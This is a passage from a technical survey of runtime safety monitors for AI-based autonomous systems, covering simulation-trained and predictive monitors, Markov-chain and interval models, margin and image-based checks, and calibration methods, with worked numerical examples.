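Developers can run the complete system in a simulator and label each run by whether a safety property failed. These labels show whether a classifier's mistakes endanger the vehicle, which measuring the classifier alone does not. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) describe an early version of this approach in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*. They used TaxiNet, the network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line, and treated it as a black box.

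Developers first write a short program that defines the situations to simulate. In this case, the time was between 6 am and 6 pm, it rained in a third of the runs, and the aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centre line, turned by up to 30 degrees. Software drew situations at random from this program and ran them in a flight simulator. To satisfy the safety property, the aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there.

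The simulator records many quantities that a real aircraft cannot measure, so the developers keep only those that will be available and reliable in use. Torfah and colleagues suggest weather and time of day, and advise against the camera images and TaxiNet's own output, since the monitor is meant to check these. The developers then cut each run into short windows and label each window by what happened a few steps later, so the monitor learns to warn in advance. When two windows contain identical observations but have different outcomes, developers can conservatively label both as violations or average how close each came to violating the property.

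Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations. Even a coarse description of the monitor's possible inputs has 6,144 combinations (16 times of day, 6 types of cloud, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions, and skid marks present or absent), so the monitor had to generalise from a small sample. The team trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no tests, and weighted errors so that the trees missed fewer dangerous situations but raised more false alarms.

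A tree that used only the weather, the time and the starting position raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow confused TaxiNet. It raised far fewer alarms on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. But the aircraft still left the runway in many runs near the 1,000-foot markers, where long skid marks covered the centre line. The team then gave the monitor information about skid marks over the last ten time steps. The new monitor switched to a stand-in for manual control after ten steps on a marked stretch, and back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed it. More simulations would probably not have helped the earlier monitor, because it had no information about the runway surface.

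Torfah and colleagues support this with example runs rather than rates of missed violations and false alarms. A real aircraft would also need some way to detect skid marks, perhaps from a map of the runway. TaxiNet had also learned from images made in the same flight simulator, so the experiment doesn't show whether a monitor trained in the simulator would work at a real airport.

### Retraining on counterexamples

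A counterexample is a case that the monitor gets wrong, either a missed violation or a false alarm. Torfah and colleagues proposed searching for counterexamples systematically. Developers train a first monitor, simulate the system with the monitor switched on, add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain. They repeat this cycle until the monitor is good enough or stops improving. Torfah and others later expanded the method into a framework for learning monitors of an operational design domain (ODD).

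In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) tried a variation of the framework on a simulated car that must not hit a parked one. The monitor received the steering angle, the distances from the car's two front corners to the parked car, and how fast these distances were changing. It used five time steps of data to predict a collision one second ahead, and the car braked when the monitor raised an alarm. Cluitmans ran 50 training cycles, each with 2,000 new simulations.

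The results depended heavily on the difficulty of the scene. In the simplest scene, the monitor also received a signal showing whether the two cars were in the same lane, and checking that signal alone was enough to prevent any collisions. In a less restricted scene without the signal, the collision rate fell almost to zero after about 20 cycles, while the alarm rate stayed fairly steady. In the hardest scene, the car had to pull out from a parking space behind the parked car. Few collisions occurred, but towards the end the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run, which made it almost useless. Monitors from the early cycles worked better, so it makes sense to keep the best one found rather than the last.

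False alarms are also harder to label once the monitor can intervene. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the alarm may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Repeating the run without the monitor would show which, but in Cluitmans's set-up braking changed the sequence of random numbers that controlled the rest of the simulation, so the two runs were not comparable. Cluitmans therefore measured how often the monitor raised any alarm, whether false or not.

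Another way to use simulations efficiently is to choose the most informative one next. Junges, Seshia and Torfah, in *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, developed a method of this kind for systems whose behaviour is uncertain. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, applied the idea to a simulated car with several neural networks that can steer it. Their monitor estimates the probability that network c will violate the specification in conditions ξ, such as the weather, the time of day and the distance to the next car:

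P(violation | c, ξ) = σ(θ_c · ξ)

Each steering network has its own weights θ_c, and σ again converts any number into a probability. In each round, the learning program picks the network and conditions for which its estimate is least certain, runs the simulation, records whether the car broke the specification and refits the weights. After training, the monitor selects the network with the lowest estimated probability of a violation. If that probability is above a set limit, the monitor hands control to a slow fail-safe controller.

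Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested the monitor with 15 steering networks, each trained for different conditions. When the car used a weighted average of all 15 outputs, it violated the specification in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the runs with pedestrians and other traffic. With the monitor at its most permissive setting, which allowed a false alarm rate of 30%, the car violated the specification in about 20% of the lane-keeping runs and 30% of the runs in traffic.

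The team also proved that, with enough rounds, the violation probability of the chosen network approaches that of the best network available. The proof assumes that the formula above describes the true probabilities. Even if it does, the chosen network can still be unsafe. If every network fails nine times in ten in heavy rain, any choice among them satisfies the guarantee, and safety depends on the monitor estimating the risk correctly and switching to the fail-safe controller.

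In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) instead learn a probabilistic model of the system itself. They repeatedly test the model against the system, correct it where the two disagree, and calculate the risk of a violation from the corrected model. Their monitors compared well with those learned from recorded data alone.

### Operating conditions derived from data

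Sometimes developers have plenty of operating records but few failures and no written limits. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from the records. Each record is a point whose coordinates are quantities such as altitude and speed. Around record i they place a smooth bump, α_i, which equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the bumps into one score, the affinity:

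α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α_i(x))

If two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 at a new point and the rest contribute nothing, the affinity α is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A high affinity means that the conditions resemble the records, which is some evidence that the assumption holds. However, α is not a calibrated probability, so 1 − α is not the probability of a violation.

Where records lie close together, their bumps are wide enough to bridge the gaps, while an isolated record gets a narrow bump. If developers have examples of forbidden conditions, the method shrinks the most influential bumps until the affinity at those points is below a chosen limit. A new condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold, which developers set using held-out records. For example, they can set it so that the probability of wrongly excluding a new record is at most 10%, provided new records come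 from the same source as the old ones.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance, where they could compare its results with a known ODD. They used 622,110 records for a system that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for one that gives horizontal advice. With the 10% threshold, more than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. The records did not cover large parts of either ODD, and the 10% limit gives no protection there. As a monitor, the method would rarely accept conditions outside the ODD but would raise many false alarms on conditions inside it.

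The method handles holes in the data better than a convex hull, which is the smallest envelope without dents around all the records. A convex hull fills in every hole, even one that exists because those conditions are dangerous. In a test with a deliberately excluded region, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after it was given examples from the region.

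Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds conditions where data is dense, which are not necessarily safe. The derived ODD includes dangerous conditions in which pilots often flew and omits safe conditions that nobody recorded. They also did not test the method with mislabelled records or after a distribution shift. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* ties the boundary more closely to the system's behaviour by combining data with models of the controller and the vehicle's motion. From these it derives a specification for the perception network that keeps the whole system stable, then uses that specification to find suitable operating conditions. Unlike the density method, this requires trustworthy models of the controller and vehicle.

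## Predicting a violation before it happens

Most of the monitors described so far judge present conditions, such as whether fog is too thick for a sign classifier. A predictive monitor estimates whether a safety property will fail in the near future, so that the system still has time to respond. The monitors that Torfah and colleagues and Cluitmans trained in simulators were of this kind. The quantity such a monitor estimates is a conditional probability:

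P(the property fails within the next h steps | o₁, …, o_t)

Given the observations so far, o₁ to o_t, the monitor estimates the probability of a violation within the next h steps, where h is the horizon. A longer horizon cannot lower this probability, because every violation within 10 steps is also a violation within 20. Estimates from two monitors are therefore comparable only if both use the same horizon.

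The same observations can usually come from several states of the system. Skurka and colleagues first define the risk for each true history of the system, then average these risks over the histories that fit the observations, weighted by the histories' probabilities. Suppose an aircraft's camera shows a clear runway. With probability 0.9 the runway is clear, and the chance of a near collision is 0.02. With probability 0.1 the camera has missed a truck, and the chance is 0.6. The average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078. A monitor that always reports this average has the lowest possible mean squared error, and Skurka and colleagues call it the ideal monitor. Its estimate is still too high whenever the runway is clear and far too low whenever the truck is there. More training would not reduce these errors, but a better camera might.

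### Learning from a slow checker

A model checker is a program that works out from a mathematical model whether a system can violate a property. Running one continually from the system's current state would give predictions as precise as the model, but this is usually too slow to do on board. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes neural predictive monitoring, in which developers run the checker in advance and train a neural network to imitate it.

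Developers sample many states, for example positions and headings of a vehicle that must avoid two obstacles, and label each by whether the property holds from there. If the state fully determines the future, one simulation is enough to label it. If the system could evolve in several ways and nobody can assign them probabilities, a state counts as safe only if every possible future is safe, and establishing this takes a model checker. Sometimes the checker can't determine whether a state is safe, and Cairoli and colleagues then label it unsafe. The network learns to predict the label from the state, and in use a single pass through it replaces the whole check.

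For systems with random behaviour, developers simulate many futures from each state and use the share that violate the property to estimate the risk. When violations are rare, accurate labels require many simulations. If the true risk is 1%, 50 simulated futures will contain no violation about 60% of the time, and the network then learns from a label of zero.

When part of a system's state is hidden, a single observation may not be enough to predict a violation. A photograph of a moving car, for example, doesn't show its speed, so a monitor that receives only photographs needs several in a row. Developers can train one network to predict violations directly from recent observations, or train one network to reconstruct the states and another to predict violations from them. Cairoli and colleagues cover both options only for systems whose current state determines their future, and they consider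 the combination of hidden state and several possible futures an open problem.

The choice of training states also affects where the network makes errors. The stated goal is to minimize errors over a chosen distribution of states, so a network can meet it and still be wrong about states that the distribution rarely includes. Sampling uniformly over all possible states covers these cases better, but sampling from recorded runs is closer to ordinary use.

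### Using an agent's own estimates

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many such agents estimate the total future reward they would get from taking each available action. This estimate is called the action's Q-value. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that reads only these values.

One monitor is a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained on the Q-values from many runs of a trained agent, with each run labelled safe or unsafe. To make learning easier, each Q-value is divided by a fixed number d and rounded up, and states with the same results are treated as one. With d = 5, a state with Q-values of 12 and 3 becomes (3, 1), and so does a state with 14 and 4, but a state with 16 and 3 becomes (4, 1).

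At each step the monitor outputs the probability that the run will become unsafe, with a confidence interval. On three standard test problems it predicted violations accurately about halfway through the run, with few false alarms. Developers can choose which part of the interval to compare with the alarm threshold. Using the upper end gives earlier alarms but more false ones.

The monitor doesn't process the agent's camera images or other inputs, so it can stay small and work with any type of input. However, it cannot distinguish between states to which the agent assigns the same values. Zolfagharian and colleagues consider it reasonable to merge such states because the agent perceives them as identical. But if the agent mistakes a dangerous state for a harmless one, the monitor may make the same mistake, and rounding makes this more likely. The method also requires a fixed set of separate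 actions and an agent that always chooses the same action in the same state.

### Learning a Markov chain

A program can learn a small model of the system's behaviour and calculate the risk of a violation from that, instead of learning to predict violations directly. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one to another. The monitor, ProbGuard, is designed for agents built on large language models, but it needs only a record of states, so it also works for other systems. The paper reports the probability that the property will keep holding, so the probability of a violation is one minus that figure.

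The running example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Developers choose yes-or-no conditions, called predicates: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, the robot has been away for ten minutes. The answers at each moment form a string of bits, so (1, 0, 0) means that the stove is on and the robot has been out of the kitchen for less than ten minutes. Developers then record runs and count how often each string follows each of the others. The stove came on in 31 of 184 transitions from the starting state, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

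A move that never occurred in the recorded runs would get a probability of zero, even if it is merely rare. Wang and colleagues avoid this by smoothing the counts:

P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of moves out of i, and k_i is the number of valid moves out of i. Moves that developers rule out, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination, keep a probability of zero.

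A chain with four states and invented counts is enough to show the calculation. In state K the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. In state A the stove is on and the robot is away. Dinner is finished in state D, and in state U the robot has been away too long. Every run ends at D or U. Suppose the recorded runs contain 19 moves from K to A, 79 from K to D, 17 from A to K and one from A to U, and no other moves are valid. Smoothing gives:

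K → A: 20/100 = 0.2  K → D: 80/100 = 0.8

A → K: 18/20 = 0.9  A → U: 2/20 = 0.1

Let s_K and s_A be the probabilities of never reaching U from K and from A. Then

s_K = 0.8 + 0.2 s_A

s_A = 0.9 s_K

Substituting the second equation into the first gives s_K = 0.8 / 0.82 ≈ 0.976, so s_A ≈ 0.878. The probability of a violation is about 2.4% while the robot is in the kitchen and 12.2% while it is away. If the threshold on the probability of staying safe is 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on.

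Without smoothing, s_A would be 0.932 and the monitor would not intervene. The difference comes mostly from a single recorded move to U, whose estimated probability is 1/18 without smoothing and 2/20 with it. When a dangerous move is rare and there are few runs, smoothing can determine whether the monitor intervenes.

State D matters as well, because if the robot began cooking again after every dinner, it would eventually break the rule with probability 1, and both s_K and s_A would be zero. For a system that runs indefinitely, the calculation needs a finite horizon.

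### ProbGuard in tests

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs and gave a warning before every violation, up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But the average warning time was under a second in three of the seven scenarios, and in one it was 0.01 seconds, too short for any response. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor then raised a false alarm on every safe run, so the longer warning is not evidence of better prediction.

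In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small, older language model, controlled a simulated robot. When the predicted probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either halted the task or added a warning to the model's prompt. The warning named the rule at risk, the current state and the move that made a violation likely, and the model could then change its plan.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
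|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline's task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but about 87% of runs ended with the task incomplete and no unsafe behaviour, so much of the safety came from stopping the robot before it had done anything useful. The warning also reduced unsafe behaviour more, and kept more task completion, than halting at a threshold of 0.5.

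The calculation assumes that the next move depends only on the current state, which is false in the stove example. State A is the same after one minute away as after nine, so the monitor estimates a 12.2% risk at both times. Developers could add a predicate that tracks whether five minutes have passed. For traffic laws with a deadline, such as setting off within ten seconds of a green light, Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state. But each new predicate can double the number of states, and developers then have to estimate many more probabilities from the same recorded runs.

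Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculated that the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to be 95% sure that the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. For driving, smoothing made the required number impractical, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time and other moves have probabilities below 1 in 100,000. They therefore went back to unsmoothed counts for driving, which lowered the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs but again gave unseen moves a probability of zero. An event that happens in one run in 50 is more likely than not to be absent from 30 runs. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that more runs cannot correct for badly chosen predicates.

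### Worst-case risk when the state is hidden

ProbGuard assumes that the monitor can determine the value of every predicate at every step. But an aircraft approaching a runway, for example, has only noisy estimates of where the ground vehicles are. A hidden Markov model accounts for this noise by including the probability of each possible observation in each state. After every observation, the monitor updates the probability of each hidden state and averages the risk over all the states, weighted by those probabilities.

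The probabilities in such a model come from a limited number of runs, so some will be wrong. Skurka and colleagues replace each exact probability with an interval and report the highest risk that any model within the intervals would give:

M(τ) = max R_H(τ)

Here τ is the sequence of observations, H is any hidden Markov model whose probabilities lie within the intervals, and R_H(τ) is the risk of a violation according to H. The smallest example has three states. The system starts in a state that looks blue, then moves to a safe state with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 or to a violation with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Both of these states look orange. If the monitor receives blue and then orange, the risk over the next step is between 0.1 and 0.3, because the safe orange state doesn't lead directly to the violation. The monitor reports 0.3.

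The intervals start out almost as wide as possible and narrow as runs accumulate. If the system left a state N times and made a particular move k times, the program updates each end of that move's interval as follows:

new end = (n × old end + k) / (n + N)

The number n is the weight given to the old interval. The program uses a smaller n when the new data contradict the old interval, so that the interval changes faster. If the old interval is 0.1 to 0.9 and n = 10, a move that occurred 18 times in 90 gets a new interval of 0.19 to 0.27, and one that occurred twice in 10 gets 0.15 to 0.55. Parts of the system that the runs rarely reach therefore keep wide intervals, and the monitor overstates the risk there, which is safer than understating it.

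Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor's output is never lower than the ideal monitor's if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. They also prove that the intervals converge on the true probabilities as the number of runs grows without limit. Neither result ensures that the intervals contain the true probabilities after a finite number of runs. For example, if the true probability were 0.3, a count of 18 in 90 would be unlikely but possible, and the interval of 0.19 to 0.27 would not contain 0.3.

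The team tested the method on simulated problems for which they could compute the ideal monitor's answers. In one with 1,170 states, an aircraft descends towards a runway that vehicles may cross, and the monitor uses 15 observations to estimate the risk of a collision in the next 25 steps. The team averaged each monitor's error rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This makes every monitor's miss rate look high, because few cases trigger an alarm at the highest thresholds. The interval monitor missed 71.3% of violations and raised false alarms on 17.4% of safe cases, close to the ideal monitor's 72.5% and 16.4%. A regression model trained directly on the observations missed 74.8% of violations. A neural network designed for systems without randomness missed 38.3% but raised false alarms on 50.3% of safe cases.

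In a problem where one robot tracks another, an ordinary hidden Markov model had almost the same average error rates as the ideal monitor. But compared with the exact probabilities, it understated the risk for nearly half of the observation sequences, while the interval model almost never did. The interval model raised the average false alarm rate from 17.1% to 21.4%. Most of the ordinary model's understatements were small, but in another problem, built around rarely visited states, it rated some high-risk sequences as low-risk.

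Skurka and colleagues also focus new simulations on the sequences with the widest gap between the highest and lowest possible risk. In a second robot problem, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference in the airport problem.

The method depends on developers listing the right states and possible moves in advance. When the team withheld some variables in a simulated game of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor understated the risk for some sequences. Size is also an obstacle. On an airport problem with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's, possibly because violations were rarer. Learning on a version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

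### Predicting the margin

Other monitors predict by how much a property will hold or fail. For a car that must stay at least c metres from every obstacle, the margin, or robustness, is the smallest distance to any obstacle over the next few moments, minus c. The margin is positive if the property holds and negative if the car comes too close. Cairoli and colleagues train networks to predict margins as an alternative to yes-or-no labels. Margins give the network more to learn from because they distinguish a car that barely keeps the required distance from one that stays far away, while a yes-or-no label marks both as "safe".

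In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) use margins to avoid raising alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced motion very unlike the training data while the margin stayed high, so unfamiliarity predicted failure poorly, as it did in the image tests by Guérin and colleagues.

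One monitor takes the last five states of a vehicle, uses a neural network to predict the next five, and calculates the margin by which the predicted path satisfies the specification. It then subtracts an allowance for error, based on how much earlier predictions overstated the margin, and raises an alarm if the result is negative. Suppose the predicted path passes 0.45 metres from a wall and the minimum allowed distance is 0.3 metres. The predicted margin is 0.15 metres, so with an allowance of 0.2 metres the monitor raises an alarm. The allowance comes from an adaptive form of conformal prediction. Over a long run, about 90% of the true margins are at least as high as the reduced margins, even if conditions change. This percentage is an average over time, so it doesn't give the probability of a violation in the next five steps.

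In unfamiliar conditions the predictions get worse and the allowance grows, which causes false alarms. The monitor therefore saves the situations in which its predictions were worst. Developers train more networks on these situations, and the monitor switches to whichever network best fits the current motion.

In one test, a small race car drove through hallways with five of its controller's 21 laser rays missing. With the adaptive allowance alone, the monitor caught 56% of the violations, no more than with a fixed allowance. After the additional training it caught 94%, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 76%. The improvement came from training on runs with this fault, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new fault. On a racetrack with up to five other cars, the monitor caught 98% of violations, but only 59% of its alarms were correct.

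A more serious limitation is that Lin and colleagues assume the monitor receives error-free information about the vehicle's position and every obstacle. The missing rays degraded the controller's data about the hallway but not the monitor's. On a real car, the same broken sensor might well supply both the controller and the monitor.

Margins are also hard to interpret when a property combines different quantities. In the pole test, the margin is the smaller of two numbers: 12 degrees minus the pole's angle, and 2.4 units minus the cart's distance from the centre. A pole at 11 degrees and a cart at 1.4 units both have a margin of 1, although the pole is almost at its limit and the cart has over 40% of its room left. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier driving monitor based on margins. At its lowest threshold, that monitor gave no advance warning in three of their seven scenarios.

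### Properties expressed over images

Cameras supply pixels rather than exact positions, and two papers from May 2026 propose ways to check properties from images. Both methods evaluate whether a property has held so far and do not forecast violations, but their outputs could serve as the predicates or margins that a predictive monitor needs.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses a pretrained image encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings, so developers can define a condition with reference pictures instead of training a new detector. For example, they can define "the gripper is empty" with pictures of an empty gripper. The condition holds while the current embedding is within a distance ε of the nearest reference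 embedding, and the margin is ε minus that distance. In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin falls from 0.082 to 0.035 to 0.006, then turns negative in the fourth frame, when the robot has grasped the object.

Developers can combine such conditions into properties about order, for example that the robot must grasp an object before placing it. On three simulated tasks, the monitor's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1, was 0.817. This was slightly higher than the 0.790 scored by the better of two monitors that detect unfamiliar embeddings. On recordings of real robots, Kapoor and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a small vision-language model, but they used only five recordings.

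The monitor got the order of steps wrong in one of the five, where the encoder gave similar embeddings to different steps. Adjusting ε can't fix this kind of error, because if an empty gripper and a full one have nearly the same embedding, a larger ε accepts both and a smaller one rejects both.

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, train a network to estimate physical margins from images, such as a robot's clearance from pedestrians. They wanted operators to be able to change the rules without retraining the network. The margin of any rule that combines basic conditions with "and" or "or" can be computed from the network's estimates, because the margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins and the margin of "A or B" is the larger.

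The monitor was tested in two versions. The first estimates seven margins for the current moment and stores them. To check whether a condition has held over the last 16 steps, it takes the smallest stored value, so one bad estimate can make the result wrong, and the allowance for error has to cover the worst estimate. The second version directly estimates 70 quantities, such as the smallest clearance over the last 16 steps. These are harder to learn, but the errors do not accumulate. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the allowance for a 16-step condition on the space in front of the robot was 2.25 in the first version and 0.56 in the second. When the condition reached back only one step, the first version needed the smaller allowance, 0.21 against 0.33.

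The second version also did better on recorded traffic from the self-driving company Waymo, though both were very cautious. One safety condition held 62% of the time, but the second version confirmed it only 32.6% of the time and the first 16.3%. Hoxha and colleagues gave the network simple overhead pictures drawn from the recorded data, so the test did not include the difficulty of judging distances from a car's own cameras.

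## Turning a monitor's score into a probability

Most monitors output a score between 0 and 1. This score is a probability only if the monitor is calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the cases it scores 0.9 are violations. Training a network doesn't ensure calibration, because a classifier can keep lowering its training loss by pushing its scores towards 0 or 1 even after it gets every training example right. Its scores on new inputs are therefore often too extreme.

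Other scores are not based on frequencies. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) describes a monitor that checks whether a simulated car moves as a safety proof assumes. It outputs 1 if recent observations fit the assumed equations, and otherwise the share of possible parameter values that a program has searched and found inconsistent with the observations. We have no reason to expect this share to match how often the assumption holds.

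### Measuring calibration

Ruchkin and colleagues measure calibration in three ways. Their definitions concern confidence that an assumption holds, but the values are the same for the probability of a violation, p, which the formulas here use:

Expected calibration error = average of |P(V | p) − p|

Maximum calibration error = maximum of |P(V | p) − p|

Conservative calibration error = maximum of (P(V | p) − p)

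P(V | p) is the actual frequency of violations among the cases to which the monitor assigns p. A monitor is conservative if its conservative error is zero or less. A positive error means that the monitor understates the risk for at least one value of p.

Few cases share exactly the same p, so analysts sort them into bins and compare each bin's average estimate with its violation rate. Ruchkin and colleagues used ten bins. Here is a smaller example with invented results for 1,000 cases:

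| Average estimate | Cases | Violations | Violation rate | Rate minus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 42 | 0.07 | +0.02 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | 120 | 84 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

The expected error is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the cases: 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.046. The maximum error is 0.15, from the bin at 0.90, where the monitor overstates the risk. The conservative error is 0.10, from the bin at 0.60, where the monitor understates the risk. The conservative error matters more to a developer whose main concern is missed violations.

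A well-calibrated monitor can still fail to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. Since 236 of the 1,000 cases are violations, a monitor that always outputs 0.236 has zero error on all three measures, even though it gives every case the same estimate. Ruchkin and colleagues describe this as a way to "cheat", so they also report the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise). The constant monitor has an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.18. The monitor in the table is less well calibrated but has a better Brier score of about 0.12.

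### Platt scaling

Platt scaling corrects a monitor's scores without retraining the monitor. It converts a score m into log-odds, LO(m) = log(m / (1 − m)), then stretches and shifts the result before converting it back:

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · LO(m) + d))

With c = −1 and d = 0, the score stays the same. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, which would suit an overconfident monitor. A score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), and a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.91. Changing d multiplies all the odds by the same factor.

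A program chooses c and d to minimise a loss on labelled cases from outside the training set. Ruchkin and colleagues use a weighted loss:

−Σ [(1 − λ) a log m′ + λ (1 − a) log(1 − m′)]

Here m′ is the confidence that the assumption holds, and a is 1 if it did hold and 0 if it did not. Setting λ to 0.5 gives ordinary Platt scaling. At 0.8, the loss for confidence in an assumption that turns out false is four times the loss for equal doubt about one that turns out true. If the assumption holds in 90% of cases, the loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.69, so the monitor would report a 31% probability of a violation when the true figure is 10%.

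Ruchkin and colleagues tried both settings on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. One monitor estimates whether the vehicle's position and heading are within the range for which the safety proof succeeded. Increasing λ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered this monitor's average conservative error from 0.26 to −0.04 but raised its expected error from 0.10 to 0.25. Its AUROC barely changed, because Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order.

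The weighting worked less well for the monitor that checks the car's equations of motion, reducing its conservative error only from 0.28 to 0.24. The monitor became more cautious on average, but less so when its confidence was above 0.9, where caution matters most. Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it can't correct every pattern of errors.

### Correcting for the base rate

A monitor is calibrated for a particular mix of violations and non-violations. Developers often collect as many violations as they can, but violations may be rare when the monitor is in use.

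Most alarms are false when violations are rare. If one input in 1,000 is a violation, and a monitor catches 95% of violations and raises false alarms on 5% of other inputs, then about 1.9% of its alarms are correct. Per 100,000 inputs, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Catching every violation would raise the share of correct alarms to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

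A calibrated score needs a correction when the base rate changes:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate in the calibration data and b′ is the base rate in use. If a score of 0.9 was calibrated on data in which half the cases are violations, the old odds are 9 to 1 and b / (1 − b) is 1. If violations make up 1% of cases in use, b′ / (1 − b′) is 1/99, so the new odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11. The probability of a violation is therefore 1/12, or about 8.3%. In the Platt formula, this correction changes d but not c.

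The correction assumes that only the proportion of violations differs between calibration and use, while the distribution of scores within violations and within non-violations stays the same. This assumption might fail if developers calibrated a monitor on thick artificial fog but the vehicle mostly met thin fog, because the monitor would probably give lower scores to violations in thin fog.

Developers also need to know the base rate of violations in use. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same score of 0.9 means a probability of only 0.9%. This rate is hard to measure when violations are rare. At a rate of 1%, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 300 inputs.

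### Conformal prediction

Unlike Platt scaling, conformal prediction offers a guarantee about new cases. It works with any classifier and a limited number of calibration cases. Cairoli and colleagues apply it to the neural networks they use to predict violations.

Developers first set aside labelled calibration cases that they do not use for training. For each one, they compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the score that the classifier gives to the true label. When a new input arrives, the program tries each possible label in turn, computes the nonconformity score it would have, and compares this with the n calibration scores:

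p-value = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

The program then returns the set of all labels whose p-value is above ε, the error rate the developers chose. This set contains the true label with a guaranteed probability of at least 1 − ε.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the classifier gives a new input 0.7 for "violation" and 0.3 for "safe". The nonconformity scores are 0.3 for "violation" and 0.7 for "safe". If 24 calibration scores are at least 0.3 and three are at least 0.7, the p-values are 0.25 for "violation" and 0.04 for "safe". With ε = 0.05, the set contains only "violation". With ε = 0.03, it contains both labels, so the monitor can't decide between them. With ε = 0.3, the set is empty, and Cairoli and colleagues would not trust either prediction. The p-values are not probabilities of the labels, and they don't add up to 1.

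When violations are rarer than ε, a monitor can meet this guarantee by always returning "safe". Cairoli and colleagues therefore describe a label-conditional version, which compares each possible label only with calibration cases that have that label. The guarantee then applies separately to violations.

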